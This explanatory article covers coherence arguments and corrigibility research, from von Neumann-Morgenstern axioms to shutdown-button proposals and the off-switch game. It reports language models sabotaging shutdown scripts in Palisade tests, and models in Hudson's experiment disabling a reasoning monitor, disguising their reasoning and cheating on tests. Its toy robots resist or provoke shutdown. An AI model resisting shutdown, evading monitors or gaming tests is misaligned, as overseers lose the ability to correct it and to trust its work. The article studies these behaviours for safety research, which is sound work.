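The theorem is about preferences among *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
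2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers any gamble that has X as one of its prizes to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

Someone who would refuse to take any risk of death, however small, to gain a dollar violates continuity, because she prefers her current situation to every gamble between gaining a dollar and dying.

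An observer can use the axioms to work out a person's utilities from her choices. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, and Oslo to staying at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Continuity implies that some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, is exactly as good to her as Oslo. If that chance is 60%, Oslo has a utility of 0.6. Now consider a coin toss between Oslo and home. Independence implies that she can replace Oslo with the gamble she likes equally well, which leaves a 30% chance of Rome. So the coin toss has a utility of 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0, and she should prefer a 35% chance of Rome to the coin toss.

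### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improving AI systems would maximise expected utility, because choosing in any other way could make them lose resources for nothing. Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he considers how anyone could know how an AI that nobody has seen would reason. He starts with an agent that has circular preferences. It will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. After three swaps it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer.

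Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a case as a money pump only if the victim knows in advance what it will be offered and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The argument about AI has three steps. First, a highly capable AI will avoid such losses. Second, any agent that avoids them maximises expected utility. Third, any agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals, so it will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

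The reasoning behind the first step, as Shah (2018) presents it in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, is that if people could notice a superintelligent agent making exploitable mistakes, so could the agent. But he adds that the agent might leave a mistake alone because fixing it wasn't worthwhile. For example, an agent with circular preferences about fruit loses nothing if nobody trades fruit with it.

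People have survived with such inconsistencies for a long time. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, which should not change anyone's preference if independence holds. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that humans still have these inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

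*Will AI avoid exploitation?*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines the argument. According to Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict how an expected utility maximiser will behave. He still thinks that understanding why the argument fails helps people decide how to model advanced AI.

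### Preferences with gaps

The second step has drawn the most technical criticism. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems cited for it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem describe what follows from their axioms and do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. But it assumes the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

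Thornley thinks completeness is the doubtful axiom. An agent forced to choose between two things will pick one, but this doesn't show that it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it has an extra dollar. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, she has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, which completeness rules out.

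In the money pump against her, she starts with the egg and a dollar. She can swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She has no preference either way at each swap, so she may accept both and end up with the egg but without the dollar.

But her preferences don't force her to accept both. Thornley suggests that she follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule never goes against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she can think ahead. Suppose the rule excludes option X because it is worse than Z, which she turned down earlier, and leaves her with Y. The rule would go against her preferences only if Y were worse than X. Then Y would also be worse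 than Z, so she would have seen that every option ahead was worse than Z and would not have turned Z down.

One critic replied that an agent following this rule behaves as if it valued the album at least as much as the egg and the dollar. That is true of a single run, but if she had started with the album, she might have traded it for the egg alone, since she would not have turned down anything better. No utility function over possessions fits both runs, because the album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg and the dollar but no more than the egg alone.

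Shah disputed the title of Thornley's essay with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and no circular series of moves makes it pay a positive total. Then if it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, it would not pay to move from C back to A, because those three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only circular preferences. As Shah acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

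The two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated. The assumption matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms require the agent's preferences to be complete. He offers a money pump argument for completeness, but if that argument fails, his case for the other axioms fails too. Thornley has since proposed deliberately giving AI systems gaps in their preferences so that they don't resist shutdown.

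### A market with no single utility function

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion from economics: a market of utility maximisers can be impossible to exploit without being a utility maximiser itself. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he recalls asking what the utility function of the world's financial markets is, since traders quickly remove any opportunity for free money and this seemed to mean that the markets must be maximising something.

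*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates this with two traders and two goods. If Alice has p peppers and m mushrooms, her utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m, so peppers matter more to her. Bob's utility is the reverse, log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m. Alice therefore spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers, and Bob spends one third of his. If there are 100 of each good and Alice owns a share s of the total wealth, both goods sell out when a pepper costs (1 + s)/(2 − s) mushrooms. That price is 1.5 mushrooms if Alice has 80% of the wealth and about 0.67 if she has 20%.

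So if an outsider offers one mushroom for one pepper, no one in the market accepts in the first case but someone does in the second, even though the market's total holdings are the same in both. No utility function of those total holdings can account for both outcomes, because how the market trades depends on who became rich earlier.

Yet once Alice and Bob have made every trade that benefits both, no series of voluntary trades with outsiders can leave them with fewer peppers and fewer mushrooms in total. If one did, neither would be worse off, since each agreed to every trade. But then they could have divided their original goods so that each got the same final amounts, and shared what was left over, which would have made both better off. That contradicts the assumption that they had no such trades left.

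Wentworth later argued that such systems tend to turn into utility maximisers. For example, suppose Ann and Ben form a committee in which each has a veto. One proposal is worth 10 to Ann and −1 to Ben, and the other is the reverse, so the committee rejects both. But if they don't yet know which proposal will come up, and the two are equally likely, both gain from promising not to veto, because each can then expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 instead of 0. A committee that keeps this promise behaves as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

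In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that this argument assumes a short-sighted rule, under which the system rejects any trade that one of its members dislikes. Someone who owned the egg and followed this rule would refuse to swap it for the album, even if she could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. An agent that thinks ahead can make both swaps without deciding how many dollars the album is worth. So the argument gives agents with gaps in their preferences a reason to plan, and sometimes to make binding agreements, but it does not show that they must settle on one utility function. How often they would do so depends on which agreements they can make and enforce, and real traders can't write contracts for every possible future.

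### The twitching robot

Shah's main objection is that we can't infer anything about an advanced AI's behaviour just from the fact that it maximises expected utility. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible, so it maximises U.

A robot that does nothing but twitch can be described as a utility maximiser. If it twitches left, then right, then right again, the utility function can give 1 point for twitching left at the start, 1 for twitching right after one left twitch, and 1 for twitching right after left and right. The robot scores 3 out of 3, while one that twitched left, right and left would have scored 2. The robot has no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because the utility function is only a record of what it does. A robot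 that tried to maximise its number of twitches would have a reason to, since it could twitch more if it secured its power supply.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. Shah's construction uses an agent whose every action has a known result. In that setting the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories, and an observer can always invent such a ranking with the actual history first.

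The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has been money-pumped if only her final location matters, since she paid to end up where she started, but if the whole history matters, she paid for a holiday. Utility functions over final states rule out too much ordinary behaviour, while utility functions over histories are consistent with any behaviour. The argument for danger therefore needs a separate reason to think an AI will care mainly about results in the world.

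Defenders of the argument point out that developers often train AI systems by rewarding results, and that this training works against any tendency to waste resources by going in circles. This reasoning is sensible, and Shah himself thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI. But it depends on facts about training and what developers choose to reward, which are not part of the theorem.

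### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts the logic of Shah's objection but thinks it leaves out how inconsistency can change an agent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the one it first bought for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if one part of the program favours saving money and another favours better memberships, and the program weighs them differently each time, then the program, its makers or its users have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

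Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble what it was before. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue its aims more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it, so she does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. This seems the most defensible version of the coherence argument, but it is a forecast about how systems change, and no theorem supports it.

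Another response to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" repeatedly, and adding a model of the world and a utility function would make it longer without making it more accurate. A chess program's moves are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand.

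Shah replied that this definition covers too much if it is meant to identify dangerous systems. Some of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, but that is no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. A defender of the definition answered that it is meant to include harmless things such as mice, and that a system is more dangerous when the optimiser that best models it is more powerful. Another commenter pointed out that the definition is little help in judging a proposed AI design. To tell whether the utility model predicts a system best, people must first work out how the system behaves, and if they can do that, they can check directly whether it will deceive people.

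### Utilities measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer, repeating each question with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modeled the probability of choosing x over y as Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ(x) exceeds μ(y) by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the predicted probability of choosing x is about 84%.

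More capable models matched this pattern more closely, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, and by one calculation GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

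Critics noticed that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. Suppose a system picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the fitted utilities show a mild preference for X, although the system usually picks whatever comes first. Defenders answer that order is another source of the variation that the utility model already includes. This is statistically valid, and averaging over both orders does stop position from favouring any one outcome. But if small changes in wording can reverse a choice, the fitted utilities are a poor guide to what the system will do when it faces the same choice in a different form.

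The design also can't detect preferential gaps. A model that must answer A or B can't show that it is unable to rank them, so an even split of answers looks like indifference. The finding that preferences become more complete with scale is therefore not evidence against Thornley's doubts about completeness.

Even if a utility function fit a system's choices perfectly, that would not show that the system has goals. A well-informed language model asked to pick the taller mountain in each of hundreds of pairs would give complete and transitive answers that fit a numerical scale almost exactly. The scale would be height, and the fit would not mean that the model wanted tall mountains. Answers about which outcome is better could likewise reflect what the model has learned about how people usually rank outcomes. A good fit shows that one list of numbers summarises many choices, and it can predict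 answers to similar questions. Showing that the system pursues the outcomes with high numbers requires looking at what it does when its actions can bring them about.

### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined a measure of goal-directedness based on a system's actions. It resembles the proposal to call a system goal-directed if a utility function predicts it well. They start with a candidate utility function and consider policies that choose better actions more often. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), so a larger β shifts probability towards better actions. They choose the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than assuming that every action is equally likely.

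Consider a mouse at a fork, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, a β of about 2.2 predicts this exactly. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always turned right would score 0, because the location of the cheese doesn't help predict which way it turns.

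But if the utility function may depend on the turn itself, "turning right is worth 1" predicts the second kind of mouse perfectly, so that mouse also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues address this problem, which also arose with the twitching robot, by requiring the user to specify which utility functions or features of the world to consider. The measure can then distinguish a system that responds to the cheese's location from one that just repeats an action, but only for goals that someone has thought to test. A high score also doesn't indicate danger, since a reliable thermostat would get one for keeping a room at 20 degrees.

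A model may fail at a task through lack of skill or lack of effort. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured each model's skill on subtasks, worked out how well it could do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested fell short of what their skills allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The instructions supplied the goal in these tests, so the results measure how fully a model pursues an assigned task and give little evidence about any goals it might have of its own.

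## The shutdown button and corrigibility as a property of utility functions

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The robot has a similar reason to resist a change of goal, since with a new goal it might not fetch the coffee. Such resistance is a serious problem if the people who wrote the goal made a mistake.

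In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong named the property that such people would want. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to shut it down, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures, or at least reports when they break, and makes sure that any system it builds is corrigible too. To have something they could analyse, Soares and colleagues then narrowed the problem to a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function with five properties:

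1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They did not know of any utility function with all five.

### A robot with a button

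In the toy model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores how well the agent does its normal work, and another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

Suppose U_N assigns a value of 10 to a factory robot's work, U_S assigns a value of 0 to a shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that the operators will press the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it spends a little time disabling the button, which lowers the value of its work to 9, its expected utility is 9, so it disables the button. Raising the value of a shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the robot then does best by frightening the operators into pressing the button. Removing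 both incentives would require the two values to match in every situation the robot might face.

*Utility indifference* makes them match by adding a correction. For any first action a, let N(a) be the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, S(a) the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. The agent gets U_N if there is no press, and U_S + N(a) − S(a) if there is one. The expected utility of a is then

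(1 − p) × N(a) + p × (S(a) + N(a) − S(a)) = N(a).

The probability of a press no longer affects the calculation. The robot now values leaving the button alone at 10 and disabling it at 9, so it leaves the button alone. Once somebody has pressed the button, the robot can't change the correction, so it does best by shutting down properly.

But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. If the robot could use the copper in the button's wiring to do 0.1 more work, it would value dismantling the button at 10.1 and would dismantle it. The fourth property also fails, because the robot would build a helper that ignores shutdown commands if that took slightly fewer resources than building one that obeys them.

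The formula can even give the agent a reason to cause a press. N(a) is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are. Suppose good and bad days are equally likely, and the robot's work is worth 10 on good days and 0 on bad days. If presses are unrelated to the kind of day, N(a) is 5. If the robot arranges for someone to press the button on every bad day and no good day, the average includes only good days, and N(a) rises to 10.

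One could instead define N(a) as what would happen if something outside the model prevented the button from being pressed, regardless of the day. This removes the incentive, but the agent still plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It might light a furnace that needs watching until evening, even if the operators will almost certainly shut the agent down at noon. The correction subtracts S(a), so any damage the unattended furnace does after the shutdown doesn't affect the agent's choice.

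Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has pointed out that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button may still have a reason to deceive people or kill them all with a bioweapon, because they can interfere with its work in many ways besides pressing the button.

### Whether to call the result "corrigible"

In 2019, Koen Holtman continued this work by defining six properties, five of them from the 2015 list, and designing a safety layer based on indifference. He proved that agents with this layer have the six properties under stated conditions, and sometimes used "corrigible" as shorthand for having them.

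Alex Turner objected that having a formal property that *might* correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations does not make an agent corrigible. In his paper's abstract, Holtman described corrigible agents as ones that will not resist authorised people who try to change their goals, and promised a way to add corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Turner read this as a claim about how real machines would behave once people used them. In his own work, Turner writes "POWER" for the formal quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea.

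Holtman replied that mathematicians commonly use a word both informally and as a label for a definition, and trust readers to tell the two uses apart. He thought capital letters would not stop anyone from complaining that a definition fails to match their intuition. He also thought Turner was asking for a perfect guarantee, which nobody can give.

They also disagreed about what a button press is. Turner asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent doesn't need to, because it stops on any press. Holtman preferred an occasional accidental stop to relying on a machine to recognise people correctly in an emergency. This is sensible engineering, but calling the agent "corrigible" obscures the fact that the design replaces obeying one's overseers with stopping on a signal.

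Holtman's shorthand is harmless in a proof, where the definitions are nearby, but riskier in an abstract, which many people read without them. Holtman had assumed that people in the field would connect the word with the 2015 list, but found later in 2019 that they meant many different things by it. He has since tried to avoid the word in his technical papers.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

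Elliott Thornley's proposal uses the preferential gaps he defended in the debate about coherence. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. He wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent would rather make ten paperclips than five before a noon shutdown, but has no preference between shutting down at noon and in the evening.

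In real choices, an agent is uncertain about when it will be shut down. Thornley proved that these preferences, together with some further conditions, make an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. In a simple version, the agent calculates an action's expected utility given each possible shutdown time and adds the results.

Suppose a robot's work is worth 3 if it shuts down at noon and 10 if it runs until evening. Blocking the shutdown button reduces that value by 1 in either case, but raises the chance of running until evening from 50% to 99%. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 with 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.93, and blocks the button. Thornley's agent adds the values without weighting them by probability, so it compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 2 + 9 = 11, and doesn't block the button.

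Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the noon command fails only once in a million times. The agent would still give up 2 units of work in the morning to gain 5 in the afternoon, when it will almost certainly have been shut down, because it gives equal weight to losing 2 on the short trajectory and gaining a net 3 on the long one. Hudson concludes that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility. He is defending a rival proposal, but his objection does follow from the agent ignoring the probabilities.

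Thornley and colleagues have also trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay their shutdown. A trajectory earned less reward if the agent had recently chosen others of the same length. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to collect coins efficiently whichever length they chose. Training can therefore produce this behavior in very small worlds, but it is much harder to know whether a capable system would keep to it in situations unlike its training.

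### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson wants agents to accept any change to their goals, including shutdown, that arrives through a channel their developers have approved. His definition compares a world where approved updates work normally with an otherwise identical one where they arrive but leave the agent's goal unchanged. A goal is corrigible if the best actions are the same in both. The coffee robot fails this test because it has a reason to avoid its operators only if their updates work.

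His method turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent is first given the ability to refuse updates freely, so it never has a reason to work to prevent them. It is then given a new goal, which scores each action by how well the agent could expect to do on the *old* goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent receives this score when it chooses the action, even if it accepts an update, and it gets a small bonus for accepting. The new goal is *myopic*, meaning that the agent considers only the score for its current choice.

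Suppose a robot can go straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With illustrative values and a bonus of 1, the scores are:

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
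| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The robot goes straight under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the old one and accepts shutdown under the new one, as its developers want.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that it does not reduce performance before an update is requested. The performance result assumes that an action's effects do not depend on the agent's goal. He also proves that no other corrigible goal does better when judged by the old goal. An extension covers agents that build other agents, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

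Hudson calls his definition fairly strict because it allows updates to any goal at any time, but it is very loose in another respect. It rules out resisting an update only when the reason for resisting is what the update would do to the goal. For example, a myopic robot might score 1 whenever it smashes a shutdown button and 0 otherwise. Smashing the button is its best action whether or not updates work, so its goal is corrigible by the definition. The theorem that the new goals are corrigible is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The bonus for accepting updates, which comes from the construction rather than the definition, is more reassuring.

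The method also shares a weakness with utility indifference. Hudson notes that it doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so loses it no utility, so developers have to make sure that disrupting the channel always lowers the agent's utility. The robot that wanted copper wire would still take the button apart. Hudson also warns that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect of something else it does, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

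He tested the method in three experiments. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. Only one tile was an approved shutdown channel, so the agent was supposed to disable the other. Over 64 training runs with both tiles active, agents trained with his method accepted the approved shutdown 89% of the time, about as often as possible. The other kinds of agents each accepted it less than 10% of the time.

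The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. One of the rival agents got a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target. It should have learned to accept, but did so in only 9% of runs. All the agents had first trained on examples in which they refused shutdown, so the rivals may not have trained for long enough to unlearn refusing.

In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. In one version, agents trained with Hudson's method accepted about 98% of these updates, while ordinary agents refused about 95%. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well, but it led agents to pass up ripe fruit and seek out supervised unripe fruit to get updated.

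The third experiment used three language models and programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. The models had information that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, so accepting correction did not make them behave well otherwise.

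These models were given a description of the goal in their instructions rather than trained to have it, so the result shows that they can follow such a description. None of the experiment's three conditions included a plain request to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

### Measuring power and manipulation

Harms thinks corrigibility is a single, simple property. He compares working on the 2015 list one item at a time to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together. In 2024 he tried to define the whole property at once, as giving an overseer power without changing what she values.

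His example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. He measures her power over her diet by comparing what she gets by acting on her real values with what she would get by acting on random values, judging both results by her real values. In both cases, any servant who responds directly to her values, instead of to her orders, sees only the random values.

Alice orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15%, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If she acted on random values instead, every food would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise it to about 57. But if they ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her face, her power is zero, even though she gets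 that food every time. This measure of power captures something important about being in charge that a measure of satisfaction would miss.

AI's *empowerment* of Alice is her expected power when it acts minus her expected power when it does nothing. Harms could not stop there, because an AI might give her more power by first reshaping her values. His measure of corrigibility is therefore

empowerment × similarity,

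where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the values she is likely to have if the AI acts with those she would have if it did nothing. The random values in the measure of power come from a distribution fixed in advance that favours simple ones. If they came from the values she was actually likely to have, the AI could increase her measured power by making those values more random.

The similarity term penalises good influences as well as bad ones. Suppose Alice's empowerment is 50 and an AI has not affected her values, so the similarity is 1. Discussing philosophy with her would raise her empowerment to 52, but would change her values enough to reduce the similarity to 0.9. The AI's score, which is the product of the two, would fall from 50 to 46.8, so it would refuse to discuss philosophy even if she asked.

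The term can also stop the AI from protecting Alice. When someone else would brainwash her if the AI did nothing, the AI gets the best similarity score by letting it happen, or even by producing the same change itself. Harms suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI paused for a moment, which would let it build her a fortress on request. He still had no definition that separates manipulation from influence people welcome.

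Harms noticed that measuring power as a difference also causes trouble. Suppose a kitchen serves two dishes, and Alice is equally likely to prefer either. If she values her favourite at 80 and the other at 70, and always gets what she orders, acting on random values would give her 75 on average, so her power is the difference, 5. If she finds the other dish revolting and values it at −100, acting on random values would give her −10, and her power is 90. An AI that maximises this measure would prefer the second kitchen, even though Alice's dinner would be no better there and ordering the wrong dish would be much worse for her.

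Harms wrote from the start that the measure "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he means by corrigibility, and he later added a warning that it is critically flawed. He still thinks the concept is sound and that developers should train AI systems on carefully chosen examples of it rather than on a formula.

### Whether manipulation has a clean definition

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that no useful definition exists. He thinks people ordinarily treat a person's will as uncaused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to Bob's will and call it manipulation. If we trace it to Ahmed's own will, we say he acted freely. But everyone's desires have causes, including upbringing, hunger and conversation.

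Byrnes worries that a capable AI will not keep this everyday picture, because the better it can predict how its actions affect people's desires, the less sense it will make to treat those desires as uncaused. People who are good at influencing others already tend to describe this as "counsel" or "inspiration". An AI that wanted some outcome badly enough might likewise shift people's values gradually while classifying each step as helpful advice.

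Byrnes also criticised Harms's similarity term, arguing that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the term concerns what people want for its own sake, not their plans. In his example, an AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not tell him harrowing stories about pigs suffering in order to change how much he cares about them. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated the point, but said he didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

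Harms's distinction works well for the shop example but is harder to apply to the pigs. Learning how farmers treat pigs may make a person care more about them, and it is not obvious whether her values have changed or only her understanding of what they require.

Byrnes acknowledges, comparing the case with intuitive physics, that a confused everyday concept can still be closely related to a precise one. One commenter described deception, without mentioning free will, as one party telling another something false or incomplete to further its own preferences, and the other acting on the resulting mistake. Another suggested that an AI could aim for people to fully understand its evidence without aiming for them to reach any particular conclusion. This seems promising, but an AI that chooses which evidence to explain first may still strongly influence what people conclude.

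A third commenter argued that any general intelligence has to divide problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must not overwrite each other's goals. A capable AI would therefore need some internal form of non-manipulation, which researchers might be able to borrow. Byrnes doubted that minds contain such separate parts. In his example, someone drying a sweater before going out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still remembers that she wants to look nice. His case rests more on the attempts he reviewed than on the origin of the concept, and none of those attempts separates good influence from bad in a way he can use.

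### Language models that disable a shutdown script

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let someone shut them down. The models solved simple maths problems on a computer they controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They could find and edit the shutdown script.

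In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow it, and in 79 of 100 when it was not. In later tests, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some models did so up to 97% of the time, and the rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

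Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unfinished, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade found that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to.

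The critics' result is good evidence against reading the early tests as a sign that the models wanted to survive. The behaviour could still do harm, because operators in an emergency may not word their instructions carefully. A model that edits the script also fails the most basic item on the 2015 list, whatever the reason.

The tests provide less evidence about the formal definitions, which concern why an agent acts as it does. A model that misreads its instructions may edit the script in the same way as a model that aims to keep working. Testing Hudson's definition would require comparing a model's behavior when it believes the shutdown will work with its behavior when it believes the script is broken. If it edits the script only in the first case, it is responding to the shutdown itself.

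## The off-switch game and deference under uncertainty

The coffee robot resists shutdown because it has no doubt that fetching coffee is the right thing to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what she values. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something she wouldn't like, so it has a reason to let her press it.

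The game has one round. The robot is considering an action, such as cutting down a tree in her garden, and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Only the human knows what the action is worth to her. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the human always decides correctly, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot waits.

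Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, under which free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it well. Here the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether the action is good for her.

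A shutdown that carries no information gives the robot no such reason. If lightning had an even chance of switching the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is less than the robot gets by switching itself off. Turner asked how Holtman's agent could tell a person pressing the button from a falling rock hitting it. The difference matters for the robot in this game because only the person knows about the tree.

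### When the human makes mistakes

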